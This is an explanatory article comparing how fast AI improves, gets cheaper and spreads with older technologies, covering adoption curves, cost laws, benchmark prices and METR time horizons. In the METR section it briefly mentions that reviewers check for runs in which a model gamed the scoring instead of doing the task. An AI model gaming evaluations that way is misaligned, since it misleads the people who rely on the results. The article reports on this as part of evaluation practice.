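# How fast AI improves and spreads compared with past technologies

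## How the speed of a technology is measured

The speed of a technology is measured by the time it takes to go from invention to product, from the first product to mass use, and from one generation of the product to the next. Scholars have measured these times for nearly a century. In 1936 Earl Pemberton traced the spread of postage stamps, which England introduced in 1840. A sample of 37 other states took close to fifty years to adopt them, according to Grübler's *Time for a Change*. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject because AI systems are improving quickly and reached mass use within a few years of their first popular product.

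Institutions care about these times because their own work is slow. A drug regulator waits for trials, a legislature holds hearings before it votes, and an insurer needs several years of claims to price a policy accurately. If a technology changes before they finish, their decisions may apply to a product that nobody uses any more. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it.

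### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

The usual terms go back to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who distinguished three stages in the 1930s. An *invention* is the first demonstration that something can work. An *innovation* is the first public use of a new product, process or practice. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) uses the word in this sense. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population of people or firms after it becomes available. It consists of many acts of *adoption*, in which one person or firm starts to use the technology. The *adoption rate* is the share of a defined population that uses the technology at a given date, under a stated definition of use.

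Grübler illustrates the stages with nuclear power. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that people could control a fission reaction. Sixteen years later, a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity, and by the mid-1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of the electricity in the United States. Nuclear power therefore took sixteen years to reach commercial use and about fifty to reach that share of the country's electricity.

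A gap of sixteen years between invention and innovation is ordinary. An analysis that Grübler cites found that the gap typically ran from fifteen to forty years for several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries. That range leaves out most inventions, because most never become products.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as an example of an innovation. He splits diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals building simple apps with AI, and later adaptation.

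A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers usually run these models in data centres and offer them over the internet, through a chatbot or inside other companies' software, so a new version can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that reach of this kind should not be confused with diffusion, which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their example from 2025 is the "thinking" models in the chatbot ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one of the old delays and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

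### Improvement, spread and replacement

A technology's speed can refer to how fast it improves, spreads or is replaced. Improvement is the yearly gain in performance or fall in cost. Spread is the rise in the adoption rate. Replacement is how quickly a newer generation or a rival technology takes over from the one in use.

The American canal network took 31 years to spread from 10% to 90% of its final length. Cars took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way to replacing horses on American roads. Grübler suspects that this was faster because horses and cars both last only about 10 to 12 years. The catalytic converter, which was introduced on new cars, also took 12 years to spread through the American fleet. A new version of an online service doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out, because the supplier can replace the old version overnight.

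Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products in the United States, from the automobile to the MRI scanner, and found that those whose core technology improved faster also tended to spread faster. The link was strongest at the start, with a correlation of 0.53 for the climb from market entry to 10% of potential users. For the climb from 30% to 50%, the correlation was 0.34, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in the regressions. Improvement did not slow as markets filled up. However, all 18 products passed 50%, so the sample leaves out technologies that improved quickly but failed to spread.

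Woo and Magee also note that adoption counts miss improvements within a product category. When a household replaces its desktop computer with a much better one, the adoption rate for desktops does not change, but when it buys a laptop or a smartphone, statisticians record the diffusion of a new product. A long run of improvement can therefore look like one technology that has finished spreading or several that have just begun to spread, depending on how statisticians define a product.

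### Exponential growth and doubling time

Engineers record improvement as a performance curve, which plots performance or cost against time or against cumulative production. Many of these curves are close to exponential, meaning that the quantity changes by a constant percentage each year. The doubling time, T, is the time in which a quantity growing this way doubles. With T in years, the quantity grows every year by a factor of

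2^(1/T)

A chip whose speed doubles every two years gets about 41% faster each year, since 2^(1/2) is about 1.41, and is 32 times as fast after a decade. If its speed doubled every six months, it would quadruple each year and be about a million times as fast after a decade. Calculated from Woo and Magee's figures, the doubling time is about two years for the number of transistors on a microprocessor and about 24 years for the power that an electric motor delivers per kilogram.

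A doubling time means little without a stated unit. For example, a machine that goes from getting 98% of its answers right to 99% has become about 1% more accurate, but it has also halved its error rate.

The measured speed of a technology also depends on whether progress is plotted against time or cumulative production. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, tracks progress over time. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made lowers the cost by the same percentage, which has been about 20% for solar panels. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* explains that the two laws give the same forecasts as long as production grows exponentially. The forecasts differ when production stalls or surges.

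Researchers disagree about whether time or experience causes the improvement. Woo and Magee favor time, partly because performance kept rising at the same pace after sales had slowed. Our World in Data favors experience, relying on a study of weapons in the Second World War, when the war, rather than falling prices, drove demand. Prices fell faster while orders grew, then returned to a slower decline when the war ended.

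### The logistic curve

Adoption cannot grow exponentially for long, because a population runs out of people who have yet to adopt. On a chart the adoption rate usually traces an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, r is the steepness of the curve, and t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Adoption is at 10% of the ceiling when the exponential term equals 9, and at 90% when it equals 1/9. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

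Suppose that 80% of households will eventually own an appliance, that the growth rate r is 0.44 per year and that the midpoint t0 falls ten years after launch. The climb from 10% to 90% of the final level then takes 4.4/0.44, or ten years. Ownership is about 1% at launch, 8% after five years, 40% after ten and 72% after fifteen.

Hall describes two mechanisms that can produce an S-shaped adoption curve. In the first, people differ in how much they would gain from the product, and each buys it once the gain exceeds the price. If most people's gains are near the middle of the range, a steadily falling price brings in a few buyers at first, then many, then few again. In the second, everyone would gain equally, but people hear of the product from those who already have it, so news spreads slowly while there are few owners. The two mechanisms can operate together, and neither requires adoption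 to reach 100%. Electric motors levelled off at around 90% of the horsepower in American factories, presumably because other motors suited some specialised uses better.

The formula's weakness is that the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. An appliance with the same steepness and 1% launch share as the one above, but a ceiling of 20%, would reach 2.2% after two years, compared with 2.3% for the original. No ordinary survey would detect that difference. Woo and Magee avoid the problem by dropping the curve and measuring speed in percentage points per year between fixed levels (0 to 10%, 10% to 30% and 30% to 50%), which are the same for every product.

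### Starting dates, users and populations

Fixed levels still leave three choices open. Imagine an earpiece that translates speech, in a country of 100 million people. Its inventor demonstrates a prototype in 2000. A company starts selling a costly version to professionals in 2008 and a cheap one to everyone in 2014. By 2018, 30 million people have tried it, 12 million use it every week and 3 million use it every day. The country has 25 million office workers, and 10 million of them use it every week.

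| What changes | Choice | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Prototype | 30% have tried it, after 18 years |
| Starting date | First sale | 30% have tried it, after 10 years |
| Starting date | Cheap version | 30% have tried it, after 4 years |
| Definition of a user | Uses it every week | 12% |
| Definition of a user | Uses it every day | 3% |
| Population | Office workers, weekly use | 40% |

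An enthusiast could correctly report that 40% took up the earpiece in four years, and a sceptic could correctly report that 3% did in eighteen years.

Survey estimates of AI adoption depend on how the question is worded and how firms are weighted. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Measured adoption rose from about 10% of firms to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report AI used in marketing or administration. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by the size of their workforce. The 32% figure is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI,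 not the share who use it themselves.

Counting adopters also misses how much they use a technology, or the intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, note that a firm where one employee uses a new tool counts the same as a firm where everybody does. They prefer measures such as card payments per person, which reflect both the share of people who hold a card and how often they pay with it. To compare technologies measured in different units, they convert intensity into a lag in years. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. In 2002, Spain was 13 years behind the United States in personal computers.

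### Learning from experience

A technology's speed affects its safety because people learn much of what they know about a product after it goes on sale. Hall, drawing on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, describes how designers change products in response to users' experience. Airlines' use of the Boeing 747 led to stretched versions of the aircraft, and most development of application software after launch responds to what users demand.

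Lessons about harm take several steps to reach a product's design. People first have to use the product long enough for it to fail. Somebody then has to gather enough failures to tell a fault from bad luck or misuse. Engineers or regulators work out a remedy, and the maker builds it into a later model.

Suppose a battery's casing cracks after three years. Investigators take two more years to find the cause, engineers spend a year designing a better casing, and the factory needs another year to start selling batteries with it, so the fix arrives seven years after the original battery went on sale. A maker that redesigns its battery every seven years can use the new casing in its second model. A maker that redesigns every year has by then sold seven models without it. The lesson still applies to any later models that kept the old casing. But if the casing has changed, the investigators have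 explained a fault in a product no longer sold, and the newer casings may have faults that no one has had time to discover.

Rapid spread shortens some of these steps but not others. A fault that strikes one unit in 100,000 each year shows up about once a decade among 10,000 units, and about a hundred times a year among ten million. Evidence of rare failures therefore builds up faster when a product sells quickly. But if a casing takes three years to crack, selling more units won't reveal the flaw any sooner, and a fast-selling product will have far more owners by then.

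Sometimes the sequence ends without a correction. Sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to forests and settlements in the United States, and during the nineteenth century inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks. Grübler writes that none of them solved the problem. The fires stopped when railways replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones.

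## Yearly improvement in past technologies and the falling price of AI

Most technologies with long cost records get cheaper by a few per cent a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the average yearly fall at about 2% for American milk, 10% for solar panels and 39% for transistors. AI is getting cheaper much faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests fell by roughly 80% to 90% a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This comparison needs some care because the AI figure covers less than two years of prices for a young product, while the figures for older technologies draw on decades of data.

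### Moore's law and Wright's law

Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls exponentially with time:

y = B exp(-mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the time in years, and B and m are positive constants. When m is small, it is almost the same as the yearly percentage fall in cost. The cost drops by 4.9% a year when m = 0.05 and by 39% when m = 0.5, because exp(-0.5) is about 0.61. For performance that rises, the minus sign becomes a plus. Researchers have used this version outside electronics, and *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) applies it to the yields of maize varieties.

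Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cumulative production in place of time:

y = B x^(-w)

Here x is the number of units ever made and w is a positive constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(-w). The 20% fall for solar panels corresponds to a w of about 0.32.

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 why the two laws agree when production grows exponentially. Suppose that x = A exp(gt), where g is the growth rate of cumulative production. Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

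y = B (x/A)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. If an industry's total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year. The same data then fit both Moore's law, which relates cost to the date, and Wright's law, which relates cost to total output.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. Each had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. The researchers fitted each formula to the data from before a chosen year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly for the reason Sahal had given: cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every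 case, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. Annual production seldom fell much in the sample, so there were few cases in which the two laws would have given clearly different forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too.

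Cost records alone rarely settle whether time or experience drives improvement. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that performance closely followed an exponential trend over time in all 28 groups of technologies they studied. The number of patents, which they used as a measure of effort, fit equally well in fewer than half of the groups. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory. Lafond and colleagues (2020) attributed the fall in the cost of military products during the Second World War to growing experience and the passage of time in roughly equal parts.

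### Rates of improvement across technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, refined sugar, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. The improvement rates for the remaining 53 therefore overstate the progress of technology in general.

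Farmer and Lafond treated each cost record as a random walk with drift:

ln y(t) = ln y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and n(t) is a random shock. In this random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. The older approach fits a straight line through the logarithms and assumes that costs return to the line after a shock. The random walk gave better forecasts, especially over short periods.

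Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, so the size of the shocks matters for any comparison with AI. DNA sequencing had the fastest average fall in cost in the dataset, with a drift of -0.84, or a 2.3-fold fall per year. But the typical shock was 0.83, almost as large as the drift. Depending on its direction, a shock of that size would have left the cost almost unchanged that year or made it fall more than fivefold.

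Researchers have directly measured improvement rates for only a few dozen technologies, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated the rest from patents. They took about five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015, each classified under both an American and an international system. They paired every American class with every international one and counted each overlap that held enough patents as one technology, which gave 1,757 technologies. For each technology, they calculated how central its patents were in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lay on the paths that linked other patents. Among 30 technologies with known improvement rates, those with more central patents tended to improve faster. Singh and colleagues used that relationship to predict the rates of all the others.

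The average predicted rate was 19.2% a year, and more than 60% of the technologies improved by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improved faster than computer chips, which improved by 36.5%. Mechanical skin treatment to remove hair and wrinkles was the slowest, at 1.9%, and computer network management was the fastest, at 228.8%. All of the 20 fastest involved software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a slightly different range for the later published version, from 2% to 216%.

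The 228.8% that Singh and colleagues report is a continuous rate, which implies that performance grows about 9.9-fold a year. They describe it as a percentage change per year, which would mean 3.3-fold growth, but their equation uses the rate as k in exp(kt), and exp(2.288) is about 9.9. The distinction hardly matters for slow technologies, and the average of 19.2% becomes 21% as an ordinary yearly increase.

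A rate of 9.9-fold is about as fast as a 90% yearly fall in price, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range for AI, but it is only a prediction. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely, if ever, tracked software performance over long periods. The technologies that researchers had measured improved by between 3% and 65% a year, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. The top prediction is more than three times the highest of those rates, so it depends on the link between citations and progress holding far outside the range in which anyone has checked it.

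### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

A fair comparison between AI and solar panels needs a unit for each that stays the same over time. For panels, the unit is a watt of capacity. For AI, Gundlach and colleagues used a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Token prices can mislead, because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer and customers pay for those tokens as well. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real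 software). For each one they fitted the equation

ln(price) = b0 + b1 logit(score) + b2 t + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 - s)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so moving from 98% to 99% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. The term b1 accounts for the higher price of better models, and b2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a given score. The price of that score therefore falls by a factor of exp(-b2) each year.

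In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a customer who cared only about those two things would not choose it. Among the remaining models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on the mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The software estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points its interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that prices rose.

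Part of the fall in AI prices came from cheaper chips, and part came from companies accepting thinner profit margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics benchmarks. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the gain from hardware left an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year. The researchers use "algorithmic" broadly, to include better training data and the training of small models on the output of large ones.

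The threefold figure depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than their figure for hardware alone. They suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. The threefold figure is best read as the pace among models that offered the best value on a particular test.

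### Higher and lower estimates

Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had earlier found much steeper price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and performance level. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They measured the price of running a whole benchmark, whereas Cottier and colleagues measured the price per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that newer models use. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Finally, their data began a year later, in April 2024, so they may have missed an early period when prices fell unusually fast. This last explanation is the weakest, since Epoch AI reported that the fastest declines in its data were the most recent.

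How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores on the science benchmark and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Any single rate for AI is an average over abilities that were new and expensive and others that were already cheap.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (October 2026) combined four estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight went to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the science benchmark, so the result is only partly independent of theirs. Two of the other estimates, based on the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard, were close to the combined figure, at 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for image classifiers.

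The fourth estimate was much lower, at about 1.1-fold a year. Researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and found that these innovations made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 would have helped large and small models alike. If this estimate is right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress has depended on companies building ever larger models.

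*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by price and found even slower declines. Token prices halved every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, while those of the most expensive models showed almost no trend. These figures do not hold quality constant. Grouping by price also hides part of the decline, because a model whose price drops far enough moves into a cheaper group.

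### The rising cost of the best models

The cost of reaching a given score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model led a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once, for example if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles.

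Higher spending accounts for some of the progress on benchmarks. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Holding the price constant made little difference in mathematics and software.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that a new ability is expensive only temporarily, because the price of any given level of performance soon drops. A customer who always wants the newest ability may never see the saving, and total spending also depends on how much people use a model. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*.

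### AI beside older technologies

The table converts the rates to yearly factors. A factor of 2 means that the cost halves, or performance doubles, every year.

| Technology | Quantity | Yearly factor | Time to halve or double | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal electricity | Cost | 1.05 | 14 years | 26 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Solar panels | Cost | 1.11 | 7 years | 34 years | Farmer and Lafond |
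| Lighting systems | Performance, predicted from patents | 1.18 | 4 years | Patents, 1976–2015 | Singh and colleagues |
| Transistors | Cost | 1.65 | 17 months | 38 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| DNA sequencing | Cost | 2.3 | 10 months | 13 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| AI, algorithms only | Price of a fixed science score, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 7 months | 19 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
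| AI, science questions | Price of a fixed score | 5.3 | 5 months | 19 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| AI, mathematics problems | Price of a fixed score | 11.7 | 3 months | 19 months | Gundlach and colleagues |

Geothermal plants represent electricity here because electricity has no single rate of improvement. Coal, for example, costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890. Some of the other units have changed over time. Farmer and Lafond note that television sets improved so much that the price of a set understates the progress. A benchmark score can overstate progress, since a model may be better value on a test than at the work its users need.

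The price of a watt of solar capacity fell 2,330-fold over 57 years, from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. At the five- to tenfold yearly decline seen in AI, a price would fall that far in three and a half to five years.

### Two years of prices against several decades

Nobody knows whether AI prices will keep falling at this pace for that long, and a short record is a poor guide. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the expected squared error of a forecast, measured against the yearly shocks, grows in proportion to

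τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of years of past data. The term τ comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and τ²/m from misjudging the trend. For a forecast five years ahead, the sum is about 6 with twenty years of data and about 21 with nineteen months. Recording prices every week would not help much, because the error in the trend depends on how long the record is. (The full formula also includes a correction for small samples, which makes short records look worse.)

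The months that Gundlach and colleagues studied may also have been unusual. Du dates a break in the market to May 2024, one month into their data, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million tokens and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14. Such competition lowers prices without making the technology more efficient, and it cannot continue indefinitely because a company can give up its profit margin only once. On the mathematics benchmark, prices fell 2.5 times as much for all models as for open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to shrinking margins. On the science questions, they fell only about 1.2 times as much.

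Young technologies may also improve faster than mature ones. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that the cost of solar panels fell by about 17% a year between 1956 and 1980 and about 10% a year afterwards. A long-run average for solar power therefore includes a later period of slower improvement, which AI has not had yet. Even in its early decades, though, solar power improved far more slowly than AI has.

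A longer record of AI prices exists, but it consists of little more than two price lists. Du notes that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall in under five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also a far better model, so the price of matching GPT-3 must have fallen at least that much. Fourfold a year is below most estimates for 2024 and 2025 but well above the 2.3-fold yearly fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

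## How fast AI's abilities are growing

In 2019, the best language models could complete software tasks that take a person about two seconds. By early 2026, they could complete about half of those that take an expert around twelve hours. The length of the tasks they could handle doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and roughly every four months from 2023 onwards. Falling prices don't capture this progress because they track the cost of performance that some model has already reached. Researchers mainly track the best models using time horizons, which measure this task length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Growth in both sped up during 2024, but neither has a natural unit like a watt or a dollar, so it is hard to say how much AI's abilities have accelerated.

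### How METR measures time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in March 2025 and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The researchers start with a set of tasks (228 in the January 2026 version). Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a clear result that a program can check. They pay professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

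An AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. It gives the model's chance of completing a task of length t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a horizon of four hours and an a of 0.7, the curve gives an 81% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 19% chance on a 32-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is 33 minutes.

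A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about four hours. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% figure is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the experts came to each task without background knowledge, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire, not for somebody who already knows the project.

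### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
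| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about 14 times in these seven years, or once every six months on average, but growth was faster towards the end. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of seven months (196 days) for 2019 to 2025, the same as METR first reported in March 2025. That is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. The doubling time is 131 days (about 7-fold a year) for models from 2023 onwards, and 89 days (about 17-fold a year) for models from 2024 onwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

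The next measurement showed no slowdown. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

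She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The evaluator had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, a few more successes or failures among the longest ones can move its 50% point by many hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

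METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

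### How reliable the trend is

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 changed less, from 165 to 131 days, which was within the earlier margin of error.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reached a similar conclusion by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the experts' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger experts had attempted the harder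 tasks. If they had, the doubling time could also be wrong.

Longer tasks are not always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Fithian points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just past the top, so some of the rapid growth in the time horizon between 2023 and early 2025 may have come from crossing it. The flat stretch can't explain the growth over the next year, from about one hour to about twelve.

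Everyday work is also messier than these tasks. METR found that AI agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI with a METR-style horizon extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

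That comparison is between the best model anywhere and the models each company was using. When Naam compared like with like, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, so the result is mainly evidence against forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a guide to ordinary research work. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is far larger than the errors ErnestScribbler considered.

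### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get almost everything right. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The test is now saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models, because a better model could gain at most 2.4 percentage points.

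The ECI gets around this by combining about 50 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI builds the index with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 88%.

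A computer estimates C, D and a by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores of about 200 models at once. Most models have scores on only a few of the tests, but the overlaps let the index compare models that have no test in common. The size of a point is arbitrary. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the rest of the scale.

On this scale, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. Scores rose by about 6 points a year between the first two models and about 15 points a year between the last two. Using a fit to the record scores, Epoch AI estimates a slightly smaller change, with growth in the ECI speeding up by 90% in April 2024. It estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

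### Tests for acceleration

Finding a bend in past data is easy, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost anything. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later results. The researchers fitted eight curves to the results up to a cut-off date, checked the forecasts, mainly over the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, which represents a constant rate of progress, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

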